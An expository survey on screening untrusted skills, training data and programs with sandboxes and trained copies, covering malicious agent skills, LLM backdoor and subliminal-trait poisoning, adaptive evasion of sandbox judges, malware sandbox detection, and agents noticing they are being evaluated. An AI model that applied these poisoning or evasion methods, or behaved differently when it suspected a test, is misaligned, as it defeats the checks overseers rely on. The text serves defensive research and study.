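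A refusal is more informative than a timeout. If the agent says it won't upload the user's passwords, the skill may well have instructed it to do so. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) gives refusals their own verdict, "harmful blocked", and still treats the skill as malicious. It reserves "uncertain" for runs with incomplete or unconvincing evidence. *MalSkillBench* also counts a refused attack as confirmation that a skill is malicious.

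Truong-Le and colleagues are more cautious. They count a refusal as evidence against the skill only if they can trace the dangerous instruction to the skill's own files, since an agent may mention an attack because it is describing a danger in general or because the skill contains a security warning.

These choices differ partly because they address different questions. A judge can learn a lot from a refusal about whether the skill contains an attack, but not whether the attack would succeed against another agent or on another try. Marking the result as inconclusive leaves the skill in quarantine, where the judge can try a different agent, allow more time or supply whatever the skill was missing.

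### What marketplace studies can estimate

Researchers have also used decoy agents and sandboxes to estimate how common malicious skills are, but the results depend heavily on which skills they chose to run.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They scanned the files for 14 suspicious patterns, with help from a language model, and flagged 4,287 skills. They ran only the flagged skills, in containers with fake keys, several times each with different inputs and a 60-second limit. During these runs, 762 skills did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside address or contacting a website that the description didn't mention. Two researchers reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries removed all 157.

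This design is good for finding malicious skills and for measuring the accuracy of the first scan. Only 3.7% of the flagged skills turned out to be malicious, so the scan was useful for choosing which skills to test but not for deciding which were malicious. The sandbox indicators weren't enough to decide that either, since the reviewers confirmed only about a fifth of the skills that triggered one.

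The 157 confirmed cases show that at least 0.16% of the collection was malicious, but the true share is unknown because Liu and colleagues never ran the other 94,093 skills. If one in 500 of those were malicious, there would be another 188 cases, more than doubling the total. There were also far fewer attackers than malicious skills, since one attacker was responsible for 54% of the confirmed cases.

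Other studies use the same kind of filter. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes running only skills that both its own analysis and an independent scanner had flagged. Zhao and colleagues began with 66,157 skills from the ClawHub marketplace, used static analysis to select candidates, and confirmed 627 (0.95%) as malicious through trials and manual review. That share is about six times what Liu and colleagues found, but the two groups used different filters on different collections, so the figures can't show which marketplace is more dangerous.

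Pandey and colleagues instead chose skills without considering whether they looked suspicious. They took 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace in July and August 2026, and ran all but three. Static analysis flagged 303 skills as threats and the sandbox flagged 44, but only 11 were on both lists. If they had run only the skills that static analysis flagged, they would have missed the other 33. They warn, however, that the sandbox reported just three kinds of threat, and that two of these are known to cause false alarms.

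The sandbox also missed a lot. Half the skills could run operating system commands, but only about one in twelve did so during the trial, because one session uses only a small part of what a skill can do. Some skills contained a setup script that would permanently change the agent's configuration, but the agent never ran the script because no other file in the skill mentioned it.

To estimate how many threats both methods had missed, Pandey and colleagues read every file in 140 skills chosen at random from those judged benign, and found no threats. If a share *p* of the benign group were malicious, the chance of drawing 140 harmless skills would be about (1 − *p*)¹⁴⁰. This falls below 5% when *p* is greater than about 2.1%, so they give 2.1% as the upper limit on *p*, with 95% confidence. That limit is reassuring for someone installing one skill, but 2.1% of the 5,971 skills judged benign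 is about 125, compared with the 206 that the study labelled malicious.

Pandey and colleagues chose skills without prior suspicion, but they left out the most popular skills and those nobody used, and a single publisher supplied 266 of the rest, so their figures don't represent either marketplace as a whole. They also ran most skills only once, without a control, so they often can't tell whether the skill or the agent caused what they saw. When they scanned 89 skills again, only 84% got the same verdict. Metano Labs, which employs three of the researchers, built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated the results.

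### Skills that recommend a harmful package later

A trial that looks for stolen files or damaged folders may miss a malicious skill that only influences the agent's choices. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, studied skills that make a coding agent more likely to choose a software package that the attacker controls. The user asks for an ordinary program, the agent writes one that uses the attacker's package, and the harm begins when someone installs the package.

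They created one such skill with each of five language models and tested them on eight security tools. Two of the three static scanners found nothing, and the third rated the skills as low risk. One of the four tools that used language models or agents detected the skills. SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox that records what the agent does during a trial, detected all five.

The sandbox did less well once the attacker adapted. The researchers revised one of the flagged skills using the reasons SandyClaw had given for flagging it. SandyClaw then rated the skill "suspicious" instead of "malicious" and recorded its behaviour during the run as benign. The revised skill still got the attacker's package into the agent's answers in about 66% of tasks, compared with about 90% for the original.

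The test was small, using five skills against one sandbox and only one skill in the adapted attack. SandyClaw also uses a language model to analyse what it records, which the researchers think may have contributed to its early success. They measured how often the agent chose the package, but didn't carry the attack through to compromising a computer.

Running the same coding tasks with and without the skill would make the judge more likely to notice the change. If the agent used a well-known package without the skill and an unfamiliar one with it, the comparison would show that the skill had caused the switch. But many legitimate skills recommend packages too, and programmers often install such skills so they don't have to choose packages themselves. The judge would still have to find out who publishes the new package and what it does, and then put the package itself through quarantine and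 a trial.

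## Can a learning system test new data on a copy of itself?

An agent that keeps its memory as text can delete a bad entry, but a system that learns by training can't easily undo the effect of a bad example, because one example may slightly change millions of weights and later examples change them again. So it is better to find a harmful example before the real model trains on it. One way is to train one copy of the model with the new data and another without it, then compare them, much as SkillSentry compares an agent with and without a skill.

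### Reject on Negative Impact

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, introduced a test of this kind called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI). They designed it for SpamBayes, a filter that learns from emails labelled as spam or legitimate. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam. To classify a new email, it combines the scores of the words in it that most strongly indicate spam or legitimate email.

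An attacker can exploit this by choosing the words in the spam that the filter trains on. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. These emails are correctly labelled as spam, but training on them makes the filter treat ordinary words as signs of spam, so it starts blocking legitimate mail. When 1% of the training emails came from the attacker, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

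RONI tests each new email, Q, before the filter learns from it:

1. From the emails it already has, the system picks a random training set, T, of 20 emails and a separate validation set, V, of 50.
2. It trains one filter on T and another on T plus Q.
3. It counts the mistakes that each filter makes on V.
4. It repeats this with new random sets, five times in all, and averages the differences.
5. It rejects Q if the average number of extra mistakes is above a threshold.

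In symbols, the harm done by Q is

harm(Q) = (1/5) Σ [errors(Tᵢ ∪ {Q}, Vᵢ) − errors(Tᵢ, Vᵢ)]

where *i* runs over the five repetitions. Suppose the filters trained without Q make 6, 5, 7, 6 and 6 mistakes, and those trained with it make 13, 12, 13, 14 and 13. The differences are 7, 7, 6, 8 and 7, so the average harm is 7. If another email raises the counts only to 7, 5, 8, 6 and 7, its average harm is 0.6. With a threshold of 5.5, the system rejects the first email and learns from the second.

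The training sets are small because one email among 21 can visibly change a filter, while one among 10,000 usually can't.

Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam emails and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. Any threshold between these figures would catch every attack email without rejecting any ordinary spam, although they call the experiment preliminary.

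RONI failed against a focused attack, in which the attacker tries to get one particular message blocked. For example, a dishonest contractor might want a customer's filter to block a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its staff. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam, but its results on other mail hardly change. RONI can't distinguish these emails from ordinary spam because the bid hasn't arrived yet and nothing like it is in the validation set.

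### Testing for one particular mistake

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, adapted RONI to look for focused attacks. Their version, target-aware RONI, measures performance on a single item, the target, instead of average performance. It trains several classifiers on small random subsets that lead to the right answer for the target, then adds the suspect example to each subset and trains again. If too many of the new classifiers get the target wrong, it rejects the example. It then goes through the data again with lower thresholds to find examples with subtler effects.

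Target-aware RONI requires the judge to know the target and its correct label, so it is more useful for investigating a mistake than for screening new data. A company could still prepare for some attacks by listing the messages it most needs to receive, such as bids and legal notices, and testing similar ones from previous years.

Suciu and colleagues also designed an attack, StingRay, that can evade both versions of RONI. Suppose an attacker wants a malware detector to accept a particular malicious app. StingRay starts with harmless apps that resemble it and gives each of them a few of its features. The altered apps are still harmless, so they are labeled "benign". StingRay discards any that would noticeably reduce the detector's overall accuracy. The detector gradually learns to associate the malicious app's features with harmless software.

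Here is a simplified example of why testing the apps one at a time fails. The detector gives the malicious app a suspicion score of 60 and blocks anything that scores 50 or more. Each poisoned example lowers the score by half a point. If the judge adds just one, the score falls to 59.5 and the detector still blocks the app, so each example passes the test. After the detector learns from 21 of them, the score is 49.5 and the app gets through.

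Suciu and colleagues tested StingRay on four systems, giving the attacker full knowledge of each:

| System | Average number of poisoned examples | Attacks that succeeded | Successful attacks fixed by RONI | Successful attacks fixed by target-aware RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 16 | 70% | Too expensive to run | Too expensive to run |
| Android malware detector | 77 | 50% | 0% | 15% |
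| Predictor of which software flaws attackers will use | 7 | 6% | 0% | 40% |
| Predictor of data breaches | 18 | 34% | Ran out of time | 20% |

The malware detector's overall performance fell by only about 1%, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the attack. Target-aware RONI did best on the predictor of software flaws, but it removed so much useful data that the predictor's performance fell to about two-thirds of its original level. The RONI figures for the malware detector cover only the 97 successful attacks on which RONI finished in time.

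### Why testing every example costs too much

The image classifier had about 50,000 training examples, so either version of RONI would have required training more than 50,000 classifiers for each threshold. The problem is much worse for large language models. Testing 10,000 examples at an hour of training each would take more than a year on one machine, and still wouldn't show the examples' combined effect.

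Testing a whole batch at once, such as everything from one website or contractor, takes less computation. The system trains one copy with the batch and another without it. If the batch does harm, the judge can discard it or divide it in half and test each half. Finding one bad example among 1,024 takes ten rounds of halving. A coordinated attack is harder to trace this way because each half may contain too few poisoned examples to cause the mistake.

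Testing a copy trained on a new batch of data can reveal attacks that inspecting the batch misses. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, created poisoned examples that evaded five kinds of filter for unusual data. Some of these filters look for examples that are far from any others, so the researchers placed theirs close together. With 3% poisoned data, a spam classifier's error rate rose from 3% to 24%. Anyone who tested the trained copy on clean emails would notice this increase.

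Another method is to estimate each example's influence from a limited number of training runs. Let U(S) measure how strongly a model trained on dataset S shows some behaviour, such as a particular wrong answer. The simplest definition of the influence of example *n* is

U(S) − U(S without *n*)

For a large dataset this is usually close to zero, even for a poisoned example, because the others have the same effect without it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, found that they could remove half of a poisoned image dataset at random without changing the wrong answer it caused. They therefore measure the average effect of adding an example to random subsets of many sizes:

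average effect of *n* = E[U(S′ with *n*) − U(S′)]

Here S′ is a random subset without *n*, and E means the average over such subsets. Lin and colleagues train models on different random subsets, record which examples each model saw, and use a regression to work out which examples best explain the behaviour. This means they don't need to train separate models for each example.

If only *k* of N examples have a real effect, the number of models needed grows in proportion to *k* log N. For a million examples of which 100 matter, *k* log N is about 1,400, so the method may need far fewer than a million models, even after multiplying by a constant. The same models can help to explain other behaviours without further training. But the judge must first choose a behaviour to investigate, and the method needs more models if an attacker spreads the effect over many examples.

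A third way to save money is to train a small model, called a proxy, and assume that the large one would learn the same things from the data. Recent experiments with poisoned language models give some idea of when that assumption is reasonable.

### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining on text that includes much of the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of this text, so larger models would be harder to poison.

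Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The poisoned documents taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a trigger sets off. The models wrote gibberish after a certain phrase and otherwise behaved normally. At every size, 100 poisoned documents were too few but 250 were enough, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

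For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the other documents were about as long, someone reading at random would find one poisoned document in every 620,000, on average. The poisoned documents contained long stretches of gibberish, so a program could probably find them, but it would have more trouble finding a backdoor that used normal sentences.

Training a copy would reveal the backdoor only if the tester then used the trigger. In further experiments, Souly and colleagues taught models to switch from English to German, or to answer harmful requests, after a trigger. The models mostly behaved normally when given a phrase similar to the trigger, so a tester who nearly guessed the trigger would probably still not find the backdoor.

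These results are encouraging for small proxies, because the smallest models learned the backdoor from the same number of documents as the largest. But the proxy needs to see all the poisoned documents. If a company trained it on a random twentieth of the large model's data, it would get only about 12 of the 250. It would probably not learn the backdoor, so the test would probably miss it even if the tester knew the trigger.

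### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Many companies train models on text that other models wrote. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" through text that has nothing to do with the trait. *Mechanist* (2026) describes the standard experiment:

1. Researchers give a copy of a base model a trait, such as a love of owls, by training it or by writing instructions for it. This copy is the teacher.
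2. The teacher answers unrelated prompts, such as requests to continue a list of numbers.
3. The researchers remove badly formatted answers and any that might refer to the trait.
4. They train a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student questions that could reveal the trait, such as "What is your favourite animal?"

The student often comes to prefer owls, although it was trained only on numbers. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, explain this with a theorem by Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect. If the teacher and student started with the same weights, a small enough training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Egan and colleagues found that traits also passed to the student through lists of names, news summaries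 and several other kinds of text, though not every animal preference passed through every kind.

Reading the data is little help here. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences and the researchers kept only faithful paraphrases. Training on them raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 points when they contradicted the preference.

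Training a copy can reveal the trait, but the copy should have the same base model as the real system, since the trait often fails to pass to a different one. The tester also has to check for the right trait, using questions that bring it out. When the training data consisted of step-by-step reasoning, Egan and colleagues saw little sign of the animal preference until their test questions asked for such reasoning too.

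The requirement for a shared base model doesn't protect against every attack of this type. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model write short answers to general questions while favouring a particular country, person or religion. They removed every answer in which they could detect the preference, but models from other families still picked it up when trained on the rest. None of the 11 data-cleaning methods they tried reliably stopped this, including having a language model filter the answers after being told exactly how the attack worked, and having a different model paraphrase all of them.

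A proxy from another model family could be misleading. After training on data that favoured Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him in 96% of tests, while Gemma-4-12B did so in only 6%. A company that used Gemma as a proxy for Qwen could badly underestimate the effect. Draganov and colleagues also found that the attack worked better on larger models within one family, so a small proxy might miss a preference that the full-size model would acquire.

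Their attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, whereas the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied depended on the number, so a judge should test for the two differently. Training a copy on the suspicious source alone helps reveal a hidden preference, because mixing in clean data would weaken the effect. A test for a backdoor needs a batch with enough of the poisoned documents, so dividing the data into many small batches could hide it.

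### Predicting a trait shift before training

Persona vectors offer a test that falls between reading the data and training on it. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. Researchers find one by comparing the model's average activations when it shows the trait with its average activations when it avoids the trait.

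To screen a dataset, researchers run the model on the proposed training answers without changing its weights. They measure how far the model's activations point in the direction of the trait, and compare this with the same measurement for the model's own answers to the same questions. If the activations for the training answers point much further in that direction, training on them will probably strengthen the trait. This method takes much less compute than training a copy and may reveal a tendency that isn't obvious in any single answer.

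The researchers have to choose the traits in advance, so a screen for flattery could miss a hidden loyalty to a company. Also, 250 poisoned documents among millions would barely change an average over the whole dataset. Egan and colleagues mention a related method by Wang and colleagues (2026), which looks for subliminal signals in a model's average internal representation of a dataset.

### Finding an unknown trait in the weights

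Egan and colleagues developed a method, STIFLE, for when nobody knows what trait to look for. They have one teacher produce several datasets for different tasks, train a separate copy of the base model on each, and compare how the weights changed. Each task needs different skills, so the weight changes that represent skills should vary between copies, but the teacher's trait should affect all the copies in much the same way.

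Suppose three copies change by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a coding skill. The average changes are 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so simply averaging the copies would mainly reveal the skill. STIFLE in effect divides each average by its variance, which measures how much the copies differ. The variance is 0.02 for the trait and about 10.7 for the skill, so the results are 50 and about 0.6, and the trait now stands out. For all the weights together, the calculation is

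*û* ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, S records how the changes vary between copies, and *û* is the estimated direction of the trait.

STIFLE always finds some direction, but that direction may not represent a trait. To find out what the direction represented, Egan and colleagues moved a model's weights a long way along it. The model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal when answering questions such as "What is the capital of France?" They could also remove this preference by subtracting the right amount of the direction from the weights, with little effect on the model's ability to do its task.

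Egan and colleagues tested the method only on animal preferences in one model with 7 billion parameters. The method also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, and a company that buys a single dataset may not have them. A trait that appears only after a trigger might not affect all the copies consistently, and they leave this case to future work. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a different test detects some hidden traits very reliably after training, but identifies conditional behaviour as the main remaining risk.

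### What a good average score can hide

Companies normally compare a newly trained copy with the old model on standard tests. A model with a backdoor can get the same score as a clean one if none of the test questions contains the trigger. Adding thousands more ordinary questions makes the average score more precise but doesn't set off the backdoor.

Averages can also hide a change that has no trigger. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, changed how often two features appeared together in images without changing how often either one appeared. In a set of 100 portraits, for example, 50 might show a smile and 50 a hat, with 25 showing both. After poisoning, 40 might show both, 10 only a smile, 10 only a hat and 40 neither. Each feature still appears in 50 portraits, so the judge has to compare pairs of features to notice the change, and 100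 features make 4,950 pairs.

Testing the copy before its weights replace the old ones still has clear advantages over reading the data. The judge can ask the old model and the copy the same questions about topics where a hidden preference would matter. The judge can also question a third model, trained on similar data from a trusted source, to help show which changes normally result from the training. In the experiments by Draganov and colleagues, models trained on clean data almost never named the attacker's chosen subject as their favourite, so a much higher rate in the copy would be a warning.

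The judge can also look for problems that nobody has specified. Draganov and colleagues had an automated auditor question the trained models, and had some models complete a sentence that began with words such as "My loyalty is to". These audits sometimes exposed an attack that had survived all the data filters, but they worked less well when the model showed the preference only after a password.

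If the copy fails, the company can delete it and keep using the old weights. It should avoid training other models on the copy's output until the tests are finished, because subliminal learning could pass on a hidden trait that those models would keep even if the company deleted the copy.

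## What does a clean trial prove?

If a newly trained copy passes every test, or a program, skill or email does nothing harmful in its sandbox, the company still has to decide how far to trust the result. A perfect test is logically impossible. The company can use statistics to estimate how much confidence a given number of clean runs justifies, but only if nobody has designed the item to pass them.

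### Why no program can detect every virus

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. Cohen had already argued in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that no program can tell viruses from all other programs without error.

Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect detector, D, which can examine any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus. An attacker could then write a program, C, that contains a copy of D and works like this:

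1. C runs D on C's own code.
2. If D's answer is "virus", C infects nothing.
3. If D's answer is "not a virus", C infects another program.

D is wrong about C either way. If D classifies C as a virus, C never infects anything, so it isn't a virus. If D classifies C as not a virus, C infects a program, so it is one. A perfect detector therefore can't exist.

Cohen extended the argument to detectors that watch what a program does. His example is a compiler, which turns the text that programmers write into a program the computer can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus, but it does this only when someone gives it the right input. To predict whether the compiler will infect anything, the detector would have to recognise such inputs by reading them, which brings back the original problem. A trial run can confirm that a program is a virus, but a program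 that infects nothing during the trial may still infect something later.

In a 1983 experiment, Cohen put a virus into a new program for displaying the structure of a Unix system and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. In five attacks, he gained full control of the system in under half an hour on average. Each infection took less than half a second, so the users who tried the program didn't notice a delay.

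Cohen's proof doesn't show that mistakes must be common, and a detector that makes some can still be useful. He suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses in order to catch many viruses. A scanner can catch any particular virus once somebody has studied it, although the attacker can then alter the virus to avoid that scanner. The proof also assumes that D always gives a definite answer, so a judge that can call a result inconclusive, as SkillSentry does, can avoid being wrong about C.

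### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that watches a program while it runs has an easier task than D, because it only has to step in before the program breaks a rule and doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Fred Schneider (2000) studied monitors that observe each step of a program and can intervene only by halting it. He showed that such a monitor can exactly enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some particular bad thing must never happen. In one of his examples, a program must not send any messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt it when it tries to send a message.

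More precisely, let σ be a run of the program and σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps. A rule is a safety property if

σ breaks the rule ⇒ for some *i*, every run that begins with σ[..*i*] breaks the rule

Every bad run reaches a point after which nothing the program does can put things right. The monitor has to halt the program before that point.

Some useful rules aren't safety properties, such as the rule that a program must eventually release any file it has locked. The program might still release the file later, however long it has held it, so there is never a point at which the monitor should halt the program for breaking the rule. Adding a deadline, such as ten seconds, turns the rule into a safety property.

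Another is the rule that what an outsider sees must not depend on a secret. Checking this requires comparing runs with different secrets, but the monitor observes only one. It can forbid all messages after the program reads a file, but this also stops harmless ones. SkillSentry avoids a similar limitation by comparing runs with and without the skill.

### Holding actions back

An edit automaton is a mathematical model of a monitor that can halt a program, suppress its actions and insert actions of its own (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, *Edit Automata*, 2003). Such a monitor can hold an action back and release it later.

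Their example is a market where customers must pay for any apples they take. Suppose a customer's program sends a request to take three apples. The monitor records the request but doesn't pass it on to the market. If the program then pays for three apples, the monitor releases both actions to the market together. If the program does anything else, the monitor gives a warning and cancels the transaction, so no apples leave the market.

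This rule isn't a safety property, because a customer who has taken apples without paying can still comply by paying later. A monitor that can only halt the program would have to either let the customer take the apples and risk that they never pay, or also stop customers who would have paid.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that if every run eventually ends, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a computer can check on a single run. It does this by holding back actions until the sequence so far is acceptable, then releasing them. If the automaton can't delay actions this way and must pass on each acceptable one before receiving the next, it can enforce only safety properties, assuming the program can take any actions in any order.

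The later paper *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) extends the theory to programs that may run forever. An edit automaton can enforce a rule on these programs if every acceptable endless run keeps returning to points where everything so far is acceptable, and no unacceptable endless run does. The market reaches such a point whenever a customer completes a purchase. Ligatti and colleagues compare the method to database transactions, and Alcatraz's commit step uses the same idea.

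The method works only if the monitor can make it look as if an action has happened, so, like Alcatraz's email stand-in, it has trouble with programs that need a real reply. Delaying some actions also changes their effect.

Ligatti and colleagues also warn that a monitor may be unable to enforce a rule that depends on facts it can't observe. "Pay only accounts that belong to our suppliers" is a rule of this kind. A monitor could hold back a payment for a year, but nothing the assistant did in that time would show who owned the account.

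### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an item does harm with probability *q* each time it runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that *n* runs all look clean is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the chance *q* that a run reveals the harm is 10%, the harm fails to appear in a single run 90% of the time, but it fails to appear in any of 20 runs only about 12% of the time.

The judge can also use the formula in reverse to find an upper limit on *q* from the number of clean runs, as Pandey and colleagues did for their sample of 140 skills. If *q* were 1%, the probability of 300 clean runs would be about 4.9%, so 300 clean runs put *q* below about 1% with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

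| How often the item does harm | Chance that 300 runs reveal it | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 run in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |

At two minutes per run, 300 runs take ten hours on one machine and 30,000 take about six weeks. Even a rare fault can matter if an item is popular. If a thousand companies each run it 100 times a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs will occur about ten times a day.

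The 95% confidence is not a 95% probability that the item is safe. That probability also depends on how common hostile items are. Let *p* be the share of incoming items that are hostile and *m* the probability that a hostile item looks clean in the trial. If every harmless item passes, the hostile share of the items that pass is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose one skill in 100 is hostile and the trial misses 12% of them, as SkillDetonate did with real attacks in their original form. About one in 800 of the skills that pass will be hostile. But if attackers learn to make every hostile skill pass the trial, the miss rate *m* is 1 and the share stays at one in 100, the same as before the trial.

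### When an attacker chooses the trigger

These calculations work best for accidental faults, such as random crashes. Clean runs put a limit on how often an item does harm under the trial's conditions, but we can infer little from them about real use unless the conditions are similar. An attacker tries to make an item that never does harm in the trial and always does harm in real use.

For example, a program might be harmless until a date next month. If the judge runs it 300 times today, all 300 runs will be clean for the same reason, so they show no more than one run would. The formula doesn't apply because the runs aren't independent.

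A secret phrase is even harder to find by chance. There are about 209 billion possible sequences of eight letters, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take more than six years. The attacker knows the phrase and can send it on the day the company accepts the item. Hidden triggers in trained models cause the same problem.

The judge can therefore learn more by varying the conditions than by repeating the same run. It can set the clock forward, try different tasks and files, and read the item's code or instructions to find conditions to test. This makes an attack harder to hide, but nobody can calculate the remaining risk, because nobody knows how likely the judge is to think of the condition that triggers it.

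### How often malware looks for a sandbox

An item can behave harmlessly whenever it detects signs of a sandbox test, as the SolarWinds backdoor did. The attacker then doesn't need to choose a date or a phrase to trigger the harmful behaviour.

In *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) measured how common such checks are. They ran 183,340 Windows programs with a tool that detected 53 known ways of avoiding analysis and, where it could, gave the program false information so that it would keep running. Among the programs that started, 32.0% of the 2016 malware and 40.4% of the 2020 malware used at least one of these techniques, compared with 8.4% of harmless programs.

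Harmless programs often check details of the computer for ordinary reasons, such as finding the mouse pointer so they can open a menu there. Maffia and colleagues therefore left four common techniques out of their figures. In tests of these four, about 92% of programs behaved the same way whether or not the tool gave them false information.

The 40% figure probably overstates how much malware would notice an automated sandbox. Most of the recent samples that used these techniques looked for a debugger, a tool that lets an analyst follow a program step by step. Only about a fifth looked for a virtual machine. Checks for virtual machines had become less common, probably because many companies now run their real servers in them, and malware that avoided virtual machines would miss those victims. But the tool could detect only techniques that somebody had already documented.

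*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) cites higher measurements, of 40–80%, and describes another problem. Malware that stops early in a sandbox leaves a short record, so a classifier trained on sandbox records can learn to treat a short record as a sign of malware. That pattern is misleading on users' computers, where the same malware may run longer.

Sandboxes now withstand most of the well-known checks. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) reports that 17 of the 228 checks in a public collection worked against at least one of four major sandboxes. But a hostile program needs only one check that works against the sandbox it is in.

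### Can AI agents tell when they are in a test?

AI agents sometimes recognise an artificial setting too. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated company workspace where agents assigned work on behalf of four employees. The agents could read the employees' messages and calendars, and some agents learned private information that affected the assignments. In their written reasoning, the agents often mentioned that they might be in an evaluation.

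A clean result is harder to interpret if the agent noticed the test. The agent might behave the same way in real use, but the judge can't be sure. With a decoy agent, suspicion could distort the result in either direction. If the decoy decides that the passwords are fake, it might follow a harmful instruction that the real agent would refuse. It might also refuse one that the real agent would follow, because it suspects that someone is testing its caution.

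Agents can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real setting as a simulation. Taraz and colleagues cite a 2026 incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The report describes agents on the real internet that repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people. Training an agent on obvious simulations could be risky if the agent learns that its actions in unusual settings have no consequences.

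### The fidelity problem

The usual response is to make the sandbox more realistic, which *MLRan* calls hardening. Maffia and colleagues filled their virtual machines with documents and spreadsheets to make them look like office computers. Realism also helps with items that, like Blackmoon, need something only a real victim has but don't look for a sandbox.

Keeping a sandbox realistic takes a lot of work because real computers keep changing. Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, looked for everyday traces that AI software leaves on a computer. Twelve kinds of trace appeared on the three real computers they used for comparison and in none of the seven sandboxes they tested. Adding a few imitation traces didn't solve the problem, because a program could easily check whether they were convincing. The operator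 would have to install the real software and keep it up to date for the sandbox to pass such a check.

Three computers are a small sample, and Sui and colleagues chose machines that had AI software. Malware that relied on this difference would also fail to attack real computers without such software. The study shows that a program could recognise sandboxes in this way, but not that malware commonly does.

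A more serious difficulty is that a realistic sandbox often has to contain the things it is supposed to protect. An attack on the company's supplier records may appear only if the sandbox contains supplier records. If the judge puts the real ones there and the sandbox fails, the attacker gets them. Some malware does nothing until it receives instructions from the internet, but a live connection could let the malware attack other people during the trial.

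| What the sandbox contains | Attacks it can bring out | What the company could lose if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An empty computer with no network | Those that need nothing from the victim | Very little |
| Invented files, fake keys and simulated services | Those aimed at things the tester thought to imitate | Little, unless the item reaches the host computer |
| A copy of the company's real files, with no network | Many of those aimed at this company | Its private data |
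| Real files and live connections | Nearly all, if the trigger occurs | Its private data, and it may also harm other people |

For most items, invented data structured like the real data is a sensible compromise. The memory in the supplier assistant's copy could be filled with made-up companies and account numbers. A trial on that copy would still reveal an instruction to forward invoices, but it might miss an attack that mentions one real supplier by name. The judge could add only that supplier's record, which would expose much less than copying the whole memory.

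### A harmless message can still be false

Even a perfectly realistic sandbox wouldn't show whether the supplier's new bank account was genuine. Suppose a thief sends the email from the supplier's own mailbox, so the sender's address is right. The company tests the email 30,000 times, on different dates and with different tasks. Every trial is clean, as it would be if the supplier had really changed banks.

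In symbols,

P(clean trials | email is false) / P(clean trials | email is true) = 1

The judge updates the odds that the email is false by multiplying them by this ratio. The ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. If 20 out of every 100 such emails are false, then 20 out of every 100 that pass the test are false too. More runs don't help, because each one multiplies the odds by 1 again.

A sandbox can help check a statement about something inside it. If a message contains a spreadsheet and the sender claims its totals are correct, the judge can recalculate them. If a programmer writes that an update fixes a crash, the judge can try to cause the crash with and without the update. To check the bank account, the company needs evidence from outside the sandbox.

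A phone call to the supplier can help establish whether the email is genuine, because the answer is likely to be different if the email is false. Suppose the supplier confirms 95% of genuine changes and mistakenly confirms 1% of false ones. If 80 of 100 emails are genuine, the company can expect confirmation of 76 genuine changes and 0.2 false ones. About 0.3% of the confirmed emails would then be false, compared with 20% of all the emails. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how one imperfect call can be better evidence than 30,000 perfect trials.

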